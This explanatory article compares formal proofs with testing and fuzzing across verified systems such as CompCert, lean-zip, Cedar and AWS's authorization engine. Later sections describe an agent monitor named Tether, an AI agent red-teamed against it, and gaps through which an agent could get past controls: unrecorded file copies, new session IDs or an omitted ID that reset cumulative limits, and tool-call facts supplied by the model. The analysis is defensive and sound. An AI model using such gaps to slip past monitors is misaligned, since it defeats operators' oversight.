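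Fonseca and colleagues also wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and reports when the proof still passes. For three IronFleet functions, the average number of attempts it needed to rediscover the problem ranged from 18 to 8,015. Such a tool finds behavior in the code that the specification doesn't require. It would miss fault (d), because the gate contains no limit on store credit to disable. Somebody who knows what the shop wants has to read the rule and notice that the limit is missing.

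### When the proof describes different code

Translating a program into a proof assistant can change the program, even when the translation looks faithful. Computer Things notes that many published proofs of binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, assumed that integers can grow without limit. In many programming languages, integers have a maximum size, and a sum that exceeds it wraps around to a negative number.

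The refund gate's theorem has this problem too if the shop deploys a Java version that counts cents in 32-bit integers. The largest such integer is 2,147,483,647. Suppose the gate has approved one cent, and the next request is for that many cents, about $21.5 million. The correct sum is 2,147,483,648, but Java stores it as −2,147,483,648. That is less than 50,000, so the gate approves the refund. The Lean proof cannot reveal this overflow, because whole numbers in Lean have no upper limit.

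One remedy is to let a program do the translation. A presentation by Lean's developers describes Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into Lean definitions. Microsoft uses it to verify its main cryptographic library, so the proofs apply to the code its engineers wrote, including the limits on the size of its integers. But the proofs then depend on Aeneas, rather than an engineer, translating the code correctly.

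Engineers can also generate the deployed program from the verified one. AWS does this with SampCert, a verified component that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. A custom program extracts the deployed code from the Lean version, so the trusted computing base includes this extractor instead of Lean's compiler.

### What random testing found in compilers

A proof about source code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates the code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to measure how often this happens. Each program has exactly one correct result and ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was almost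 certainly wrong.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, the version of GCC that came with the Ubuntu 8.04 operating system compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 to give "true". A refund gate relies on this kind of comparison. Switching off the compiler's optimizations would not have avoided every bug, since 23 of the bugs in GCC and another compiler, LLVM, occurred without optimization.

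Good compilers rarely produce wrong code. In a run of a million random programs generated by Csmith, the newest version of LLVM did so in 0.0002% of tests and the newest GCC in 0.0054%. Both had by then benefited from many of the researchers' bug reports. Csmith's programs also combine language features in unusual ways, so the error rates may well be lower for ordinary code.

One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. In one, the compiled program evaluated "−1 is at most 1" as false. All six were in the front end, an early stage that the proofs did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to some of this code.

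Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of assembly language for PowerPC processors. The compiler put numbers such as 44,432 into a 16-bit field that was too small for them. The model set no limit on the field because the developers relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to catch numbers that didn't fit. This assumption was unproved but happened to be true, so the users got an error message rather than a faulty program.

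Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimizing stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. After about six years of processor time, they had not found the development version generating wrong code of any kind. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, but only for the parts of C that Csmith uses, which exclude floating-point numbers, text strings and recursion, among other things.

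A proof about the machine code itself would not depend on the compiler being correct. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that assembly code for ARM processors matches functions written in Lean, using AWS's model of the processor. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor several AI models could get it to work for larger ones. Most proofs about software therefore still rely on a compiler. The mismatch Trail of Bits found between a Lean function's definition and its compiled code shows that this reliance is a practical concern.

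### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet and two other research prototypes, Verdi and Chapar, which also keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications and tested the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false error messages. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.

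| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network communication | 5 | Chapar applied an old update again when the network duplicated a packet |
| Disk operations | 3 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one |
| Resource limits | 3 | A Verdi server ran out of stack memory while it prepared an update for a server that had fallen far behind |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to ignore duplicate requests |
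| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers each message once, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. As a result, one user could see a reply but not the message it answered. The developers responded that Chapar guarantees consistency as long as the assumptions about communication hold. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but the guarantee does not apply when Chapar runs on a network that loses or duplicates messages.

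One of the disk bugs would be especially harmful in a refund gate. When Verdi restarted and failed to open its snapshot, it treated the snapshot as missing. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could therefore make it continue as if earlier operations had never happened. A gate that restarted in the afternoon after such an error would reset its refund total to zero and approve another $500, and the theorem would still be true of the requests since the restart.

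Verified code can still crash. The stack overflow occurred in a function that the proof assistant had generated from Verdi's verified program, because the proof did not cover how much memory the function would need. Nine of the eleven bugs in this group made servers crash or hang. In a refund gate with fault (a), each such crash could release money.

The bugs in the verification tools undermine an assumption more basic than the four premises, that the theorem was checked at all. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output once it found the number of errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had died. It then reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. This happened in practice because the copy of the prover that came with IronFleet could not start. Unlike the kernel soundness bugs of 2026, this one required no ingenious proof.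 Engineers can guard against it by regularly giving their tools a false claim and checking that they reject it.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Bug reports from one year for four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes, with at least one in each system. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified component can break a proved property only if it contains a programming mistake and a flaw in the specification or the verifier hides that particular mistake.

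A proof of the protocol would leave most of the bugs in the same reports untouched. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 (about 2%) were in the protocol, 230 were in the storage of data on single servers, and 160 were in management tools. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total number of bugs in verified and unverified systems, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. They also studied only three verified prototypes and did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware.

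The code connecting verified and unverified parts was typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes it practical to test thoroughly. The researchers' test tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But one round of testing is not enough, because an assumption can become false after deployment, for instance when an outside supplier changes its response format. If the shop's payment provider begins resending requests that time out, a gate that has worked for a year could start paying some refunds twice.

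### Fuzzing lean-zip

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude also proved theorems about it with little human guidance. As de Moura reports, the main one is that, for all data smaller than 1 GB and every compression level,

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

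The 1 GB limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the compression format. The proof used a counter that bounds the number of steps, and the counter was sufficient for data up to 1 GB. In a later version, shown in the presentation by Lean's developers, the user sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. That is what a backup program needs, since it compresses files and later restores them, but it is less useful for a program that unpacks files from strangers. The theorem would hold even if compression and decompression both left the data unchanged, so evidence that lean-zip can exchange files with other programs has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests it inherited from zlib.

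*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan used a Claude agent to attack lean-zip in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not treat the code as flawless and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with sanitizers to detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. After 105,823,818 fuzzing runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

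The more serious one was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory, the first 24 for its own records. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2<sup>64</sup>. For the largest possible *n*, the result was

24 + (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) = 2<sup>64</sup> + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read practically unlimited data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed the size of its contents as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to then, so it affected other Lean programs too. It did not make any of lean-zip's theorems false. The developers fixed it in Lean 4.29.1, released on 14 April 2026, and added checks so that similar mistakes cause a crash instead of overwriting memory.

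The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser took the size from the file's header and tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program makes this check and handles such files without trouble. In lean-zip, the same check would also have stopped the malicious file from reaching the bug in the runtime.

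The experiment can count as evidence of a gap because anyone who uses lean-zip to open an archive runs the parser and the runtime along with the verified functions, and an attacker needs only one weak part. Gopinathan had understood the announcement to mean that lean-zip contained no implementation bugs. De Moura also argues that engineers can confidently combine components that each have a proof against a shared specification, because "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". The archive parser and the runtime had no such proofs, so lean-zip as a whole did not meet this condition.

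The finding can equally count as evidence that proofs work where people apply them, since both bugs were outside the verified code. The wrong-code bugs in CompCert were similarly in its unproved front end. Gopinathan considers the absence of errors in the verified code the more remarkable result. The Claude agent, which had no information about the proofs, described the program as one of the most memory-safe it had ever analysed.

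The two readings are compatible, because one is about the whole program and the other is about the part with theorems. But the fuzzing is weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks, because the sanitizers detect memory errors, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without such a theorem, and the agent itself credited Lean's type system. The archive parser had no theorems, yet its own code had no memory errors either. To test what the main theorem adds, the fuzzers would have had to check the output, for example by comparing it with the original zlib's.

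Leaving a parser unproved used to be a reasonable way to save money. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. For a small program, AI has reduced this cost dramatically. ImperialViolet describes a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format, written in Lean. The decoder relies on a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol and determines which states can come next. Several AI models could prove four properties of the function that builds this table, in about 20 minutes and for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription:

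- the table has the right size;
- each symbol has the right number of states;
- every step from one state leads to another valid state;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

These properties rule out mistakes such as reading beyond the end of the table, but they don't guarantee that the decoder produces the right text. If someone shuffled the rows of a correct table, all four properties would still hold, but the decoder would turn a valid file into nonsense. The published Zstandard specification includes three sample tables, which the programmer used as ordinary tests, and a shuffled table would fail them.

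## What each method found when used on the same software

Gopinathan fuzzed lean-zip from outside the project, after Claude had finished the proofs. The developers of Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write policies for agents' tool calls, have instead used several methods on the same code for years and published what each one found and missed, which makes the methods easier to compare.

### Cedar's model and its production engine

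Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe two versions of the software. Applications run an engine in Rust. The developers also wrote a model in Lean, which serves as the specification and runs like any other program. The model covers three components:

- The evaluator works out whether a single policy applies to a request.
- The authorizer allows the request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.
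- The validator checks policies before anyone uses them. It compares them with a schema, which lists the application's kinds of users, objects and actions, and rejects any policy that could cause a type error, such as asking whether one user is "less than" another.

The Lean model has 1,673 lines and the Rust engine 15,693, partly because the engine includes optimizations, error messages and a parser that the model leaves out. The proofs take up another 5,714 lines, most of them about the validator. They establish seven properties of the model:

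1. If any forbid policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
2. If no permit policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
3. If the authorizer allows a request, some permit policy applies.
4. The order of the policies makes no difference, and neither do duplicates.
5. The engine may save time by looking only at the policies relevant to a request, and the decision stays the same.
6. If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error.
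7. Every function terminates.

Properties 2 and 3 are logically equivalent because the authorizer can only allow or deny. An authorizer that denied everything would satisfy the whole list. The model fills this gap by specifying which requests the Rust engine should allow.

The developers check the engine against the model with differential random testing, using policies, data and requests generated by a fuzzing tool. For parts without a model, they use property-based tests. One test prints a policy as text, parses the text and checks that the result matches the original policy.

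The engine's developers considered proving that it matches the model, but neither way of doing so seemed practical in 2024. They could have written the whole engine in Lean and shipped the C code that Lean generates, but few programmers know Lean, and tracing a fault would have meant reading generated C. The other option was to prove the Rust code correct, but the tools for that could not yet handle much of Rust's standard library.

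### Four bugs from proofs and 21 from tests

By early 2024, proof work had exposed 4 bugs and random testing 21. The developers also listed nine bugs that random testing had missed.

| Component | Found through proof work | Found by random tests | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Validator | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy parser and printer | no model | 6 | 2 |
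| Formatter | no model | 2 | 0 |
| Public programming interface | no model | 0 | 2 |
| Schema parser | no model | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 21 | 9 |

One validator bug appears twice in the table, because proof work found it and the tests missed it. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. When the developers tried to write this proof for the validator, they found that the validator would run forever on certain inputs. They found the other three bugs while trying to prove property 6.

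Many of the disagreements in the evaluator and authorizer were about what Cedar should do. Four of the six concerned the rules for internet addresses, and in one of these the model wrongly rejected a valid address. In another disagreement, the two versions counted the length of a text differently, much like the verified versions of leftpad. The developers dropped the text-length feature because it confused users more than it helped them. The random tests could reveal these mistakes because they checked the specification as well as the code. Proving the seven properties could not have revealed them, because those properties don't cover internet addresses or text lengths.

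The parser bugs also matter for security, because if the parser misreads a policy, even a correct engine will enforce the wrong policy. The test that prints and parses each policy found six bugs in the parser and printer.

### Why the tests missed nine bugs

Three of the nine involved malformed input. The policy parser crashed on some malformed policies and accepted others, and the schema parser accepted attributes it should have rejected. Cedar's generators build each policy as a syntax tree, so every policy they produce is well formed. A separate test fed the policy parser random bytes and found nothing, probably because random bytes rarely resemble a policy.

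Another three were in functions that no test called. Two of these functions handle templates, which are policies with blanks to fill in, and one converts policies to another file format.

The remaining three bugs were in components that the tests ran every day. The Rust evaluator handled the "in" operation incorrectly for some inputs and accepted text that was not a valid decimal number, and the validator sometimes failed to terminate. For the first two, the model could have supplied the right answer, but the tests never produced an input that triggered the bug. The "in" bug is the most worrying because policies use this operation to decide whether a user belongs to a group.

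Disselkoen and colleagues say the chance of generating an input that makes the validator run forever is extremely low. The termination proof had to cover such an input anyway, as with the refund gate's bypass.

### Random inputs that test very little

Cedar's developers also learned that a large number of tests can easily mislead. If they generated policies, data and requests independently, most policies would refer to users and attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. Their main generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that use both.

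A second generator writes conditions that may contain type errors. The developers kept both generators because the first produced more complicated inputs and found bugs faster. They had hoped that coverage guidance would steer the second towards valid conditions as well, so that they could use it alone.

In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions the first generator produced were simply "true" or "false", which left the evaluator almost nothing to compute. Adding a generator for expressions of every type reduced the share to 9.7%.

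The trivial conditions alone would not have weakened the 3/*N* bound much. If 355,000 of a million tests have a trivial condition, 645,000 remain, and the bound for nontrivial conditions is about 1.55 times weaker. The content of the other tests mattered more. Many conditions from the new generator compare pieces of text, and the code that handles special characters is intricate and prone to errors. Disselkoen and colleagues note that full line coverage did not reveal such gaps, so somebody has to inspect the inputs.

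### Cedar in 2026

These figures date from 2024, when each test ran for six hours a day and most got through millions of inputs. Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the tests now make about 100 million random comparisons a night. They still cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If a fault affected one order number in 2<sup>32</sup>, uniform tests at that rate would need about 129 nights for a 95% chance of finding it. The proofs have grown as well, and Torlak reports that they caught subtle bugs in the translation of policies into logical formulas, which are hard to catch by testing alone.

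Four flaws that became public in July and August 2026 were in software around the engine. NVD's *CVE-2026-55772 Detail* describes one in CedarJava, a library that connects Java programs to the Rust engine. Under certain conditions, this flaw could make the engine mistake one kind of data for another. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), the same library failed to neutralize special characters when it wrote values as policy text. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55771* (2026) describes a faulty equality check in the library, but this flaw did not affect Cedar's own decisions. The fourth, in OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), was in a component that translates web requests into Cedar actions. Comparing the Lean and Rust versions cannot find such flaws, because both receive their input after this translation.

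### Tether's proved policy and fuzzed translation

Tether, the agent monitor from November 2026 that labels files as public or sensitive, depends on a similar translation. It runs each command an agent proposes on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back the command's network requests. A component called Isolate records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data) and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, including "read", "copy" and "upload". A monitor written in Lean then checks these actions against the policy. If the monitor allows all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

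Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy in their experiments. An invariant is a property that holds throughout a run, and these hold for every sequence of abstract actions, however long:

- If the agent starts without secret data, it never receives any.
- An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights.
- Such an agent cannot change protected files either, apart from caches.
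- No agent can change a protected system file, except for files on a list of exemptions.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data reaches only the local network and the application's own services.
- No data goes to a blocked host.
- If the operator lists the permitted hosts, the agent can contact no others outside the local network and the application's services.

The theorems assume that Isolate reports the right actions. If a command copies a secret file and Isolate misses the copy, the new file keeps the label "public", and the monitor allows the agent to upload it.

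Linux offers many ways to copy a file, and Sistla and colleagues fuzzed Isolate rather than trying to prove that it recognizes them all. Their tool generates a series of file operations, which determines the correct list of abstract actions. It picks one of several concrete methods at random for each operation, then runs the resulting script under Isolate. Finally, it compares the monitor's decision and the final labels with those for the correct list. This comparison is a strong oracle, but only for the methods that the tool includes.

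The researchers also had an AI agent try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as the researchers fixed the faults they found.

On two benchmarks of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file when its task did not call for it, and in 7 it had contacted an undeclared host. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these 57. The other 17 resulted from commands that open every file in a directory, because Isolate has to assume that the agent has read all the files, including the secret ones.

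For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewing model, on the same runs:

| | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The choice of runs favours Tether, because the researchers excluded those that can be judged only by reading the content. For example, an agent that makes a harmful change to a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or hosts. Sistla and colleagues report that such runs, which no formal monitor can judge, make up 28.2% of one benchmark and 22.1% of the other. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block but cannot follow in detail.

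By the 3/*N* rule, blocking all 344 attacks would put the miss rate below 0.9% for attacks of the same kind. But the team had developed the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs and revising the rules. Although the team did not use the attackers' instructions to set the labels for each task, the runs are still not an independent test of the policy. The bound is therefore optimistic even for attacks like those in the benchmarks.

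### A specification checked against real requests

For the engine that controls access to its own cloud services, AWS proved that the implementation matches the specification. Tests then found mistakes in the specification. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how AWS replaced an old Java engine, which handled a billion requests a second, with a verified one that had to make the same decisions. The work took four years and had three main parts:

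1. The team worked out what the old engine did from its code and documentation, and wrote this down as a specification in Dafny.
2. They wrote a fast implementation in Dafny and proved that it gives the same answer as the specification on every input.
3. They built a compiler that turns this implementation into readable Java.

The team proved 52 lemmas about the specification, such as that a denial overrides any permission. Random tests against the old engine revealed 13 differences in an early version. In 2023 the team ran the new engine in shadow mode, where it processed live requests alongside the old one but its answers had no effect. This exposed seven more differences, all caused by mistakes or omissions in the specification rather than by the tools or proofs.

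In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the specification and the proofs, assuming nobody would need them. As a result, the two engines occasionally made different decisions. A specification without milliseconds can still satisfy a lemma about denials, and the proof in the second step ensures that the implementation omits them too. Fuzzing also found several bugs in the compiler, which the Dafny proofs did not cover.

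The final version agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> real requests, and AWS put it into service in 2024. For the next month the old engine ran in shadow mode, again without a difference. The 3/*N* rule shows how much this huge number is worth at AWS's scale:

3 / 10<sup>15</sup> per request × 10<sup>9</sup> requests per second = 3 / 10<sup>6</sup> per second

That is about one different decision every four days, which the comparison alone cannot rule out. The inputs came from actual use, as the rule requires, but they were not independent because customers repeatedly send similar requests. The comparison also misses mistakes inherited from the old engine. AWS accepted this because its customers rely on the existing behaviour.

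The proofs were most useful when the team changed the code. The team repeatedly made the engine faster, proved each new version equivalent to the specification, and never saw an optimization change a decision. But unrelated changes often broke proofs, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days until the team made the proofs more robust. Chakarov and colleagues argue that the link between specification and code is stronger in their engine than in Cedar, because they proved it and Cedar's developers only test it. Their argument assumes that the new compiler translates the engine correctly.

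### Whether a fuzzer would have found the same bugs

Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) argues that companies usually get similar results from fuzzing with much less skill and time. Trail of Bits looked at two well-known bugs that an automatic prover had found in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.

The first bug was in MakerDAO, which issues a currency called DAI. The total debt should always equal the total of all DAI balances, but a sequence of calls could break this rule, and the bug had been in the live program for four years. The second bug was in the lending program Compound, which used an 8-bit mask to read a list of 16 bits, so it overlooked some of a borrower's collateral and could liquidate a fully secured account. Trail of Bits wrote the violated properties as checks for its fuzzer, Echidna, which found a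 violation of the first in less than a minute and of the second within minutes on an ordinary laptop.

The experiment shows that a fuzzer can find these bugs quickly once someone has written the right property. Trail of Bits already knew which properties were false, so the experiment doesn't show that the fuzzer would have found the bugs first. Two bugs are also a small sample, and the company writes such properties for paying clients.

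The company's other arguments are stronger. Automatic provers often deliver less than a proof, because they stop checking loops after a fixed number of iterations, run out of time or analyse a rewritten copy of the program. The company also estimates that writing good properties is 80% of the work, whatever tool checks them. AWS's experience supports this, since the mistakes that remained until shadow testing were all in the specification.

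Trail of Bits goes further and says that formal verification provides additional confidence only in rare cases. Cedar's endless loop is a counterexample, because random testing missed it and a termination proof exposed it. But Cedar's developers do something close to what Trail of Bits advises, which is to try fuzzing first and prove only selected properties. They sometimes test a property on the Rust code before trying to prove it in Lean, which saves them from trying to prove something false.

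### Why bug counts do not rank the methods

Testing found 21 bugs in Cedar and proof found 4, but these counts don't directly compare the two methods. Eight of the 21 bugs were in the parser, printer and formatter, for which the developers had no model and attempted no proofs. Tests of property 6 on the Rust code found another three, all before the developers had finished proving that property for the model. If they had finished the proof first, they might have noticed some of the same mistakes then, which would have changed the counts.

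The totals also depend on what counts as a bug. In two of the 21 bugs found by random comparison, the model and the engine used different names for the same functions, and in two others the formatter dropped comments. A mistake in deciding who belongs to a group, which could give the wrong person access, also counts as one bug. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, reports 25 bugs from random comparison and the same 4 from failed proofs. That count dates from when the model was still written in Dafny.

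The number of bugs a method finds depends on how many there were to find. If Cedar's developers had written a perfect validator, their proof work would have found no bugs, but the finished theorem would give just as much assurance. A more useful comparison is which faults could remain after each method finds no problems. Once Lean has accepted the proof of property 6, the model contains no violation of that property. If a night of random comparison finds no differences, the Rust engine may still differ from the model on inputs that the generators rarely or never produce.

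### Which method catches which fault of the refund gate

The table below applies this question to the four faults of the refund gate. It assumes the engineers have written down the $500 limit as a property. No method catches fault (d), because the written rule itself is wrong.

| Fault | Property-based testing | Fuzzing | Model checking | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A malformed amount crashes the parser, and the caller treats this as approval | Only if the generator produces malformed text | Yes, probably within seconds, but the report shows only the crash | Design model: no, because it has no parser. Code: yes, up to the loop bound | No, if the definition receives the amount as a number |
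| (b) Two requests arrive together and both pass | No, if the library runs operations one after another | No, if the harness sends one request at a time | Design model: yes, with the exact sequence of steps. Code: no, if the harness makes a single call | Only if the definition lets requests overlap |
| (c) One order number bypasses the limit | Very unlikely with uniform inputs; quite possible if the library tries constants from the code | Possibly, if the fuzzer copies the values that the program compares | Design model: no, because it has no order numbers. Code: yes, probably quickly | Yes, if the definition includes the bypass, because the proof then fails |
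| (d) The written rule forgets store credit | No | No | No | No |

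## What vendors mean by "formally verified"

Whether a proof catches a fault depends on what its definitions include, and a buyer rarely sees the definitions. The vendor's page just calls the product "formally verified", which is accurate if someone has proved anything about any part of it. Many readers take the phrase to mean much more. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned the verified operating system kernel seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Yet the second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page that explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even experts can find it hard to understand what has been proved. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

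### Five things the phrase can refer to

| What somebody verified | What the proof guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A design | The steps in the design never break a stated property | Whether the programmers built that design |
| A policy language | The language combines any customer's policies by its published rules | Whether the policies are right, and whether the running engine follows the same rules |
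| One customer's policy | This policy allows no request that a second formula rules out | Whether the second formula covers everything the customer wants, and whether the application supplies true data |
| Selected functions | These functions meet their specification if callers respect the stated conditions | Whether the rest of the program works |
| The shipped program | The machine code meets its specification on a model of the processor | Whether the hardware and the surroundings match the model |

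Most buyers probably have the last row in mind. It is the rarest, and even there the proof is about a model. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a program that reads an item from a list only after checking that the item's position is within the list. An engineer could prove that, on a model of the processor, the program leaves traces in the cache only of its own variables and the items on the list. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, showed that this is false on many real processors, although the proof remains valid for the model. These processors start the read before the check has finished, which can leave traces of data beyond the list's end.

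Such a proof is still worth having. For seL4, it let reviewers set aside 7,500 lines of C and concentrate on the assumptions. But somebody has to examine those assumptions, and a buyer who thinks the proof covers everything won't look at them.

### AWS's claims for agent policies

Policy in Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service, checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes Byron Cook and Shawn Bice, two AWS vice presidents, who write that mathematical proof shows "that a system cannot behave incorrectly, no matter what inputs it gets". They are describing proof in general. They make a narrower claim about the service, which is that AWS uses Lean "to prove the correctness of the policy language".

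The general statement is true only if "incorrectly" means "in violation of a proved property". For Cedar, one such property is that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, but this doesn't protect a customer who forgets to write the forbid policy.

Cook goes further in the same article, saying that the scariest failures are those in which an agent is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended", and that formal verification eliminates this risk by proving that it cannot exist. Cedar's proofs don't eliminate this risk, because none of the theorems mention what the agent's designers intended. Leonardo de Moura's answer in the article is more careful, since it begins with the engineer stating the property.

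AWS has also described the work more exactly in *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), which claims proofs only for the model and tests for the Rust engine. The table below extends this division to the rest of the service.

| Part of the service | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's rules for reaching a decision | Proved | Theorems about the model in Lean |
| The Rust engine | Tested | Nightly comparison with the model on random inputs |
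| The language model | Assumed to be unreliable | The gateway decides without the model's consent |
| The customer's rules | Assumed to be right | Automatic checks find contradictions, but not wrong limits |
| The translation from plain language | Assumed to be right after partial checks | A language model translates; the customer should review the result |
| The routing of calls | Assumed to be complete | The gateway sees only the calls that pass through it |

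AWS advises customers to treat the language model as an untrusted actor, but the model still supplies some of the facts the gateway uses to make decisions. In AWS's example of a bulk discount for platinum customers, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity and product types come from the model's own tool call. If the model leaves "limited_edition" off the list of product types, the policy allows a discount that it should refuse, even though every theorem about Cedar still holds. To prevent this, the program that grants the discount would have to look up the products itself.

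As for the routing, AWS promises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" only for agent actions that go through the gateway.

Customers can write their rules in plain English, and a language model turns them into Cedar. AWS first checks the result against a schema generated from the tools' descriptions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. Cedar Analysis then searches for logical errors, but it would not catch a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* therefore says customers must verify that the generated policies match their requirements. It also warns against rules such as "Allow when A or B and C", which can be read in two ways.

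People are not very good at this last step without help. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to access policies. On the hardest task, 39% of answers were right without help, compared with 93% when people had a tool that gives a readable description of the requests a policy allows.

### Dogwood and rules about sequences

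Cedar doesn't keep the running total needed for a rule such as the shop's daily refund limit. In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with rules about earlier events. A Dogwood rule can require the agent to have verified the customer's identity within the last 15 minutes, or add up all transfers from the last 12 hours. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

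The extension provides less assurance than Cedar alone. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that AWS built a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on conditions about the past. Dogwood's interpreter evaluates such a condition against a log of events and passes the result to Cedar as data. Cedar's proofs cover only what Cedar does with that data, so they don't cover the log or the code that reads it.

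Fault (b) of the refund gate, in which two requests arrive together, reappears in this log. Dogwood records one event when the agent makes a call and another when the call completes. Suppose a policy caps transfers at $5,000 in total, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once. A rule that adds up completed calls allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requests instead, makes it refuse the third.

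Adding up requests has a drawback too, because refused requests count towards the total. If the shop's agent requested a $600 refund by mistake, a $500 limit on the total would refuse it and then refuse every legitimate refund in the same session until the mistaken request fell outside the time window. This errs on the safe side, but it isn't the rule the shop wanted.

A larger problem is that Dogwood's history covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session begins a new count. If the shop opened a session for each customer conversation, 100 conversations could cost it $50,000 in a day without breaking the $500 rule. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a daily cap across all of a customer's sessions among the rules the service cannot enforce,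 however they are worded.

AWS's descriptions also conflict on what happens when a request has no session ID. The documentation says the request fails if the policy engine contains any rule about the past. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) says the service generates a new ID with an empty history. If it does, a caller could escape any cumulative limit by leaving the ID out.

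Several of the same article's seven sample policies for a banking agent do not match the sentences they are meant to express. The seventh should stop the agent from trading once the human advisor has been away for 15 minutes. As printed, it permits trades unless the advisor has been active in the last 15 minutes, which is the reverse. The fourth should cap total trades at $60,000 but adds up amounts from price look-ups.

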